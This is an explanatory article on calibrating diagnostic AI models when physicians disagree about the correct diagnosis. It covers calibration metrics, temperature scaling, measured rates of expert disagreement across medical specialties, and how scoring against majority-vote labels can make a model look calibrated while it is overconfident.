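# Calibration of diagnostic AI when experts disagree about the correct diagnosis

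## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to be calibrated?

Diagnostic AI models take in information about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a written history, and return one or more possible diagnoses, usually with a probability for each. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the diagnoses turn out to be right. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of having melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the model is calibrated, about 90 of them have it. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident, and a doctor who relies on the 90% figure to diagnose melanoma will be wrong three times as often as she expects.

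The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their probability and counted how often it rained. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration has to be judged over a group of forecasts. A patient either has melanoma or does not, so a single forecast of 70% always misses the outcome, by 0.3 or by 0.7. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten forecasts of 70%, which are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven of them are right.

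Calibration matters to doctors because many treatment decisions depend on a probability threshold. If missing a melanoma does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy becomes worthwhile once the probability of melanoma passes 10%. At that point, the expected harm of skipping the biopsy (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm of doing it (0.9 × 1). This rule works only if 10% of the lesions that the model gives a 10% probability are in fact melanomas.

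*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, both ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. But NICE Framingham was miscalibrated because its estimates were consistently too high. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

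### The top diagnosis or all of them

Heart disease risk is a yes-or-no question. A mole can be any of a dozen things, and then "calibrated" has more than one meaning. The weaker and more common version is confidence calibration, which looks only at the diagnosis with the highest probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

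where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's top diagnosis, $\hat{P}$ is its probability and $Y$ is the correct diagnosis. Of all the cases where the top diagnosis gets 80%, it should be right in 80%.

Full multiclass calibration covers all the class probabilities together. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for three classes. Among all cases with exactly that output, 90% should belong to the first class, 7% to the second and 3% to the third.

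A model can have perfect confidence calibration without being fully calibrated. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 70% probability of a harmless mole, 20% of a seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth) and 10% of melanoma, when 70 of them have a harmless mole, 5 have a keratosis and 25 have melanoma. The top diagnosis is right 70% of the time, so confidence calibration is perfect, yet melanoma is two and a half times as common as the model predicted. Lane argues that in safety-critical uses generally, the right action often depends on a less likely outcome with severe consequences. Full calibration is hard to test, though, because testing it requires many cases with the same list of probabilities, and most published results cover only the top diagnosis.

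Both versions of calibration differ from accuracy, which is the share of cases where the top diagnosis is right. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer image network with a 110-layer one. The 110-layer network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A model can also be underconfident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a language model answered every question correctly in most of the test conditions, with an average confidence of only 75% to 85%. In one condition, where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it got 4 of 9 trials right at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they show how a model that is underconfident overall can be badly overconfident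 on a particular kind of patient.

### Expected calibration error by hand

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In symbols,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

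where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ cases. Here is an invented test of 200 patients, with five bins of equal width, of which the lowest two are empty.

| Confidence | Patients | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.085. The model's confidence is off by 8.5 percentage points on average, and most of that error comes from the patients whose diagnoses it was most confident in.

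A reliability diagram plots the same table, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. In this example, the first point sits slightly above the diagonal (underconfident) and the other two sit below it (overconfident). The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues caution, so a large gap may come from only four patients.

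ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 200 patients above are put into a single bin, the ECE falls to 0.065, because the model's underconfidence in the lower bins now cancels some of its overconfidence in the higher ones. Very narrow bins each hold so few patients that their accuracy is mostly luck. And if a model is severely overconfident, nearly all its cases can fall into the top bin. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, therefore reports a second measure alongside ECE, with the same number of cases in every bin. There is no agreed standard for choosing bins, so ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable.

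### Why calibration is not enough

A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. For example, if 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have melanoma, model A could ignore the photographs and output 20% for everybody. It would be calibrated, because 20% of the patients with a 20% prediction have melanoma, but it would give the doctor no way to tell one patient from another. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls such a classifier "perfectly-calibrated but useless".

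The problem is worse on real test sets because they are finite. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the constant forecast can get a lower ECE than honest, informative forecasts. Chance error is larger in smaller groups, and informative forecasts divide the cases among many groups, while the constant forecast puts them all in one.

Statisticians deal with this by using proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The best known is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, averaged over patients. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

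$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. With the plain distance $|p - y|$ and a true probability of 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, and a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30. That penalty rewards exaggeration.

The other standard rule is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that gives 99% to the wrong answer on a yes-or-no question has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Its Brier penalty on the same patient is 0.98, and that penalty can never exceed 1. The drawback of log loss, Lane points out, is that a few errors in the answer key can have a large effect on the total. With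 more than two diagnoses, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them, so its maximum is 2, though some authors rescale it.

Unlike model A, model B uses the photographs. It gives a probability of 80% to 200 patients, of whom 160 have melanoma, and 5% to the other 800, of whom 40 do. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but model A has a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50, while model B has 0.07 and 0.26. Silva Filho and colleagues explain the difference with an old result that splits a proper score into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is zero for both models. Refinement loss comes from giving the same probability to patients with different outcomes, and it is much higher for model A.

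A good Brier score does not prove good calibration, because the score mixes the two parts. If model B's probabilities were 90% and 1% instead of 80% and 5%, it would be overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.05, but its Brier score would rise only to 0.073, still less than half of model A's. So it makes sense to report both kinds of measure. *DVM-SLC*, a paper on a skin-lesion classifier, reports an ECE over 15 bins and a Brier score over 11 diagnoses.

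Miscalibration is often easy to repair after training, and the most popular method is temperature scaling. A neural network computes a raw score for each diagnosis, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, $T$, before softmax is applied. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 with $T = 2$. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a test of photographs in 100 categories.

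### The premise of one correct label

Each of these calculations requires knowing the right answer for every case. Hallenbeck had those answers, since anyone can see whether it rained. In medicine, the procedure that supplies the answers is called the reference standard. It often consists of a group of physicians looking at the same image, and they may disagree.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes how doctors' labels are used to evaluate AI in dermatology. Doctors who label photographs cannot question the patient or order a test, so they write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain what they see. The evaluators then merge several lists into one answer and treat it as certain. Baan and colleagues, who study language, trace the assumption of a single certain answer to the standard definition of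 calibration, in which a prediction is either right or wrong.

A hard label is a target that puts all its probability on one diagnosis. The simplest way to get one from a panel is to take the majority label, the diagnosis that most members chose. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) objects that this gives the same label to an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive and an image that all 10 call positive. A soft label keeps the difference by spreading probability over several diagnoses, usually according to the vote share, the fraction of the panel that chose each one. The first image would get a soft label of 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative.

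The vote share describes the people who happened to be on the panel. The expert distribution is the probability, for a given case, that an expert drawn at random from a stated pool would give each diagnosis. The pool has to be stated because dermatologists and family doctors may well answer differently. The vote share only estimates this distribution, and the estimate is rough when there are few readers. If 60% of a large pool would call a mole melanoma, a random panel of five still has about a one-in-three chance of a majority against melanoma. With a single reader, the vote share is always 100%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that this does not mean other doctors would agree. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021) derive corrections for small panels in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*. They also note that a calibrated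 50% for a diagnosis need not mean that half of the experts believe it.

Suppose five dermatologists look at the same photograph, and three call it melanoma while two call it a harmless mole. What should the model's probabilities match?

A model's calibration could be measured against the distribution of expert opinion, estimated from the vote share as 60% melanoma. It could also be measured against the majority label, which is melanoma. Baan and colleagues show that a model that exactly reproduced the experts' split would count as miscalibrated against the majority label.

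One can also treat each vote as a noisy label, an error-prone report of a true diagnosis that nobody has observed, and infer the probability of that diagnosis from the votes. If melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely before the vote, and each dermatologist is independently right 70% of the time, three votes for melanoma and two for a mole imply a 70% chance of melanoma. More complex versions estimate each voter's error pattern from the data, as *STABLEVAL* (2026) does for human and AI judges.

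Finally, the target can be a diagnosis settled later. This can be an adjudicated label, which the panel reaches by discussion or another expert decides, or an outcome such as a biopsy result. If the biopsy finds a harmless mole, the case counts as 0% melanoma, whatever the five dermatologists thought.

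## How much do physicians disagree, and about what?

Physicians disagree about diagnoses often enough that the choice between these targets matters. The rate varies widely by disease and depends on how researchers count disagreements.

### Disagreement rates by specialty

Pathologists often disagree about breast biopsies, even though a biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a test in which pathologists matched a reference diagnosis only 75.3% of the time. In the test, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 slides. Three leading experts set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide separately, then discussing the quarter on which they disagreed.

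The 75.3% is an average, and agreement varied widely by diagnosis. The pathologists' readings matched the reference 96% of the time for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. They matched it 48% of the time for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. In 35% of readings of atypia slides, the pathologists called the tissue benign, and in 17% they chose a more serious diagnosis. Atypia made up 30% of the test but only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so overall agreement is probably higher in an ordinary clinic.

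Pathologists disagree far more about some features of a tumour than about others. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, pathologists evaluated each of 405 breast tumours three times. Pairs of readings agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which a stain makes visible, and 74.8% of the time on its grade, a score for how abnormal the cancer looks.

Dermatologists who work from photographs seem to disagree more. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) had three dermatologists diagnose each case from up to six photographs and a medical history. When a clinician took the photographs, the three gave the same top diagnosis in 29.5% of cases and three different ones in 40.7%. When the patient took them, the shares were 35.1% and 35.3%. These figures are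 uncertain because the patient counts beside them do not match the percentages, and another table in the paper lists more unanimous cases than fully split ones.

The number of possible answers also affects how often physicians disagree. Rikhye and colleagues sorted the dermatologists' answers into 419 conditions, which leaves far more room for disagreement than the four categories in the breast biopsy test. If one dermatologist calls a rash eczema and another calls it contact dermatitis, they can count as disagreeing even if both would prescribe the same cream.

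Raw percentages are hard to compare for another reason, which is that two doctors will sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction is kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the doctors actually reach, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two doctors each diagnose a rare disease in 5% of their patients and give the same answer for 92% of them. That sounds impressive, but by luck alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of patients. Their kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

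Psychiatrists have used kappa to measure their agreement for decades, and some of the results are poor. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a test of draft criteria for the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient without knowing about any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were 4 hours to 2 weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. Of the 23 results with enough patients for a precise estimate, 9 had a kappa below 0.40.

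| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites together | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

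If 30% of a clinic's patients are diagnosed with major depression, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician makes that diagnosis, a second will agree only about half the time (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.50). Agreement also varies between sites. Kappa for bipolar disorder was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another, which suggests that the rate of disagreement about a disease depends on which clinicians are seeing which patients.

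Some of this disagreement may arise because clinicians ask different interview questions and patients give different answers on different days. Standardizing the questions might help. Weiyi Xie and colleagues pooled 46 studies of standardized psychiatric interviews and estimated a kappa of 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026). But the results varied widely between studies, and they are only roughly comparable with the field trial results.

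In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) used written cases instead of interviews, so every doctor who got a case read the same facts. The 1,038 doctors, who worked in psychiatry in 19 countries, chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors agreed on a case only about 55% of the time. Chance would have produced 13% agreement, so the chance-corrected figure was 0.48 (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works when each doctor sees only some of the cases). More years of experience made no significant difference.

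Agreement again varied widely between cases. For one of the nine cases, 94% of doctors chose bipolar disorder. For another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, the diagnosis the case's writers had intended. Whether a kappa of 0.48 counts as bad depends partly on the standards of the time. Boberg and colleagues point out that psychiatric researchers in the 1970s wanted a kappa above 0.7, while the DSM-5 field trials called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

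### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas test whether a few unusually strict or lenient physicians cause most of the disagreement, using three terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a steady difference between people, as when one dermatologist calls more moles melanoma than her colleagues do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. For example, a dermatologist might worry more than her colleagues about moles on young patients and less about moles on old ones, so that her overall rate is normal. Occasion noise is one person judging the same case differently at different times.

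Occasion noise, the variation in one physician's diagnoses of the same case at different times, can be large. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. That is only slightly higher than the 48% rate at which pathologists matched the expert panel on atypia.

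For the other two kinds of noise, Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health. The physicians in this dataset judge whether an AI model's answer to a health question meets a stated criterion, for example about when to refer someone to emergency care. They do not diagnose anyone. The dataset contains 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

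Borgohain and Mariathas scored each judgment as 1 if the physician thought the answer met the criterion and 0 otherwise, and then fitted the model

$$\text{judgment} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}.$$

The physician term, which measures how lenient a physician is compared with the others, accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments. The criterion term (Borgohain and Mariathas call it the rubric) measures how easy the criterion is to meet and accounted for 15.8%. The residual, which is everything else, accounted for 81.8%.

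Level noise is small, with a physician's pass rate typically differing from the average by about 7 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 points, so removing outliers from a similar panel would barely reduce disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as the sum of pattern noise and occasion noise, but their model has no term for the individual case. Even when physicians all agree that one of an AI model's answers is very good and another very bad, the difference between the answers ends up in the residual. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement over the same case makes up about 60%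 of the variance, including the 2.4% from leniency. Most of the remaining 40% reflects differences between cases that physicians agree about. Pattern and occasion noise are still the largest part, at a little under 60%, but HealthBench cannot separate them because no physician judged the same case twice.

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases would split the physicians, and mostly failed. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer, reached an AUC of 0.58, and one that used a numerical summary of the whole text reached 0.485, which is no better than guessing. Medical specialty did not help much either. The physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Disagreement is easier to predict in some tasks. An earlier model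 that Borgohain and Mariathas cite predicted expert disagreement about diabetic eye disease with an AUC of 0.78, perhaps because a blurred or borderline image is easier to recognize than a debatable paragraph.

Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. For part of HealthBench, a separate group of physicians recorded whether each conversation involved uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could reduce it.

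| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a split with the odds in the group without uncertainty. For missing context, the odds are 28 to 72, about two and a half times the odds of 13.2 to 86.8 in the group without uncertainty. For genuine medical ambiguity, the odds hardly change (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.82 to 1.25).

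Two doctors may be unsure which disease a patient has, and even lean toward different diagnoses, but still agree that an AI model was right to say the answer is uncertain. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed least about the criteria for expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and most about those for asking for more context (30.0%). The lower rate does not show that physicians agree on the diagnosis when a case is ambiguous. Conversations with missing context may divide physicians partly because the criteria for them are harder to apply. The three categories together explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

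The small number of graders limits all of these findings, since 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians. When two physicians disagree, the tie doesn't show what most physicians would say. Even if they agree, the case may still be controversial. If a share $q$ of all physicians would say that an answer meets the criterion, two physicians picked at random will split with probability $2q(1-q)$. For a case that divides the profession in half, that probability is 50%, so half of such cases will look unanimous.

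The overall rate of 22.5% could arise if physicians were divided about 87 to 13 on every case, or if they were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the other 55%. HealthBench can show that physicians split more often when context is missing, but it cannot show how divided they are about any one answer. A model would need to match that division if its target were the expert distribution.

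### Disputes over facts and disputes over definitions

None of these rates shows what the physicians disagree about, which matters for calibration because some disagreements have a right answer and others may not.

Physicians sometimes disagree because one of them overlooks something. On one slide in the breast biopsy test, two of the three experts on the reference panel at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, though all three agreed on what invasive cancer is. When the panel met, they confirmed that the cancer was there.

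In other cases physicians disagree because they lack information that someone could have given them. A red patch on the hand may be an allergy or an infection, and two dermatologists with only a photograph may guess differently. If they could ask whether the patient had recently changed soap, they might well agree. Rikhye and colleagues note that dermatologists normally deal with ambiguous cases through targeted questions, further examination or a biopsy. Physicians can also have different information, as when a patient describes a manic episode to one psychiatrist but not to the next.

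Physicians may also have all the information available at the time and still disagree about a fact it doesn't settle. For example, two doctors may look at an X-ray of a sore wrist and disagree about whether a small bone is broken. An MRI scan will usually show which doctor is right, but both may be reasoning well before the scan.

The hardest disagreements are about where a category begins. Breast cells range continuously from normal to malignant, and pathologists have divided that range into benign, atypia, DCIS and invasive cancer. Two pathologists can describe the same cells in the same way and still disagree about whether the cells are abnormal enough to count as DCIS. There may be no fact that a test could find to settle the matter. Waiting to see whether the woman develops invasive cancer would answer a different question from whether the slide shows DCIS.

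Psychiatry has many disputes of this kind, because most of its diagnoses are defined by symptoms, and the symptoms overlap. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes how this could have produced the low kappa for depression. One clinician finds that a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and records all four. Another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and records only that. They disagree about three of the four diagnoses, although they may have observed the same symptoms. Adding a category for the cases in between does not necessarily help. The manual's developers tried a new diagnosis for mixtures of anxiety and depression, and its kappa was 0, according to the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*.

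Some answers to a question of definition are still better than others, because there is sometimes a written rule to follow. In the case that most doctors labelled as either OCD or schizophrenia, the patient had symptoms of both. The doctors were using ICD-10, which ranks disorders and gives priority to the higher one, in this case schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones. Those doctors were wrong under ICD-10's rules, but the rules are a convention that a later edition could change, unlike the fact of whether a wrist is broken.

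This difference affects what a probability can mean. If a model gives each of 100 wrists a 70% chance of fracture, one can scan them all and check whether about 70 are broken. If it gives 70% for DCIS to each of 100 slides on the border with atypia, and no rule decides between the two, there is no true number of DCIS cases to check against. The 70% could still be a prediction of how many pathologists would say DCIS, but it would then describe their opinions rather than the tissue.

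Many disagreements mix facts and definitions. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated what percentage of the cells in a lung tumour carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to use immunotherapy. Their estimates differed by only 8% on average, but all three chose the same category in just 62% of the 199 cases. The categories change at 1% and 50%, so a tumour that one pathologist scores at 46% and another at 54% gets different labels. The percentage could be checked by careful counting, but the 50% cutoff is a choice.

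A single slide of atypia can involve all four kinds of disagreement. One of two pathologists may overlook a cluster of cells. Both may want to see more of the tissue, since the test allowed them only one slide per biopsy. The tissue they can't see may contain an invasive cancer that surgery could reveal. And they may draw the line between atypia and DCIS in different places. A three-to-two vote could result from any of these. Repeated readings don't distinguish them either. Pathologists who changed their minds about atypia six months later may have missed something the first time, or the slide may have been so close to the line that either answer was reasonable.

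## What goes wrong when calibration is scored against the majority vote?

Suppose a test set holds 100 photographs of skin lesions, and for each one 70% of dermatologists would call the lesion malignant and 30% would call it benign. If a large panel votes on each photograph, "malignant" wins all 100 times. A model that gives every lesion a 70% chance of being malignant matches the share of dermatologists who would say so. But scored against the majority labels, it is right every time with only 70% confidence, so its ECE is 0.30 and it looks badly underconfident. A second model that gives every lesion a 100% chance gets a perfect ECE of zero, even though 30% of dermatologists would disagree with each diagnosis.

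A developer who relied on that ECE would try to fix the first model. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 would raise its predicted probability from 70% to 84%, and T = 0.1 would raise it to 99.98%. The log loss against the majority labels keeps falling as T shrinks, so the fitting procedure would push the probability toward 100%.

### An oracle with a high calibration error

Baan and colleagues turn this problem into a general argument. They imagine an oracle, a model that knows how the panel voted on every case and states the vote shares as its probabilities. Its top diagnosis is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin. Its confidence is below 100% wherever anybody dissented. All the gaps therefore point the same way, and the choice of bins makes no difference:

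$$\text{ECE of the oracle} = 1 - \text{average vote share of the winning diagnosis}.$$

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people read a sentence and decide whether an accompanying statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One sentence describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of 100 people, 35 called the statement correct, 34 called it incorrect and 31 chose neither. Baan and colleagues used about 1,500 of the dataset's questions, each with 100 votes, to compare the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task.

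| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE averaged over the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The oracle, whose probabilities exactly match the share of votes for each answer, has the worst calibration error of the three. The last column shows that the problem isn't caused by scoring only the top answer.

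By the formula above, an ECE of 0.25 means that the winning answer got 75% of the votes on average. ChaosNLI is an extreme case because it uses questions on which no more than three of the first five people had agreed. If the winning answer averaged 95% of the votes, the oracle's ECE would be only 0.05.

RoBERTa gets a better ECE than the oracle because it makes mistakes. It matches the majority answer 74% of the time, and after temperature scaling its average confidence is close to that figure. The oracle always matches the majority answer, so it would need 100% confidence to get a good ECE. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four-fifths, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Even this test favors temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using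 the test questions themselves.

### Why majority labels pull the temperature too low

According to Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a temperature fitted to majority labels tends to be too low. They consider a group of cases with the same majority label, which only a share $q$ of experts chose, and a model whose confidence in that label is already above $q$. Lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss on these cases when it is measured against the majority label. But log loss measured against the experts' actual split is lowest when the model's confidence is about $q$, which requires a higher temperature. The fitted temperature does not fall all the way to zero because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors on other cases.

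Suppose a model gives each of 100 lesions a raw score of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign, which softmax turns into an 88% chance of malignancy. The majority label is malignant for 90 of the lesions, but on average only 70% of the dermatologists on a panel called a lesion malignant. When all the cases have the same raw scores, the best temperature makes the model's confidence equal to the share of labels that match its prediction.

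- Fitted to the majority labels, the confidence becomes 90%, with T = 0.91.
- Fitted to the individual votes, it becomes 70%, with T = 2.36.

So the majority labels make the model look slightly underconfident, while the votes behind those labels show that it is overconfident by 18 points.

With two diagnoses, a line of algebra gives the reason. Let $d$ be the lead in raw score of the majority diagnosis over the other one. Then for each case

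$$\text{log loss on the votes} = \text{log loss on the majority label} + \frac{(1-q)\,d}{T}.$$

The extra term shrinks as $T$ rises, so counting the dissenting votes always favours a higher temperature, provided the model leans toward the majority overall. The term is proportional to $1-q$, the share of experts who dissented, so if nobody dissents, the term is zero and the two temperatures are the same.

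Tao and colleagues use an artificial dataset of points in three clusters to show how much damage this can do. Experts agree about two of the clusters. In the middle one, 70% would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on majority labels and recalibrated it in three standard ways, again with majority labels. They then computed its ECE twice, once against the majority labels and once against labels drawn at random according to the experts' split.

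| Recalibration method | ECE on majority labels | ECE on sampled expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling (rescales and shifts the raw scores) | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning (replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy) | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods made the network look better on the majority labels but worse at predicting what an expert would say. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was 100% sure of every majority label would be off by 30 percentage points on a third of the cases, for an ECE of 10%. All three methods produced an ECE close to that.

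On two real datasets, temperature scaling with majority labels improved calibration against human labels, unlike in the artificial example. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced one network's ECE on sampled human labels from 4.97% to 4.29%. On ChaosNLI, it reduced the ECE of a larger version of RoBERTa from 27.79% to 10.55%. These networks were overconfident even by the standard of the majority labels, so temperature scaling reduced their overconfidence, but not by enough. For the CIFAR-10H network, the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and the full set of votes gave 3.18. The network in the artificial example started out underconfident on the majority labels, so the same procedure moved its confidence in the wrong direction. A developer who sees only majority labels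 can't tell whether temperature scaling is helping or hurting, because the ECE on those labels improves in both cases.

Tao and colleagues also argue that the error grows with disagreement. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the expert distribution, $-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of experts who choose diagnosis $k$. Entropy is zero when all experts agree and highest when they split evenly among all the diagnoses. If a model gives its top diagnosis 95% on every case, that probability is 5 points too high when experts split 90 to 10, 25 points when they split 70 to 30, and 40 points when they split 55 to 45.

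One of the argument's two assumptions is that the model's confidence doesn't depend on how much the experts disagree. If this assumption fails, the result gets stronger only if the model is more confident about disputed cases, although Tao and colleagues suggest it would get stronger either way. If the model is less confident about disputed cases, as one would hope, the error grows more slowly and may not grow at all.

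The other assumption is that the leading diagnosis loses support as entropy rises. This is always true with two diagnoses but can be false with three. A split of 60%, 20% and 20% has higher entropy than a split of 50%, 50% and 0% (0.95 compared with 0.69), but its leading diagnosis has more support. In practice, though, the average error with temperature scaling rose steadily with entropy in all three combinations of dataset and network that Tao and colleagues plotted, and on ChaosNLI it was between 19 and 25 points.

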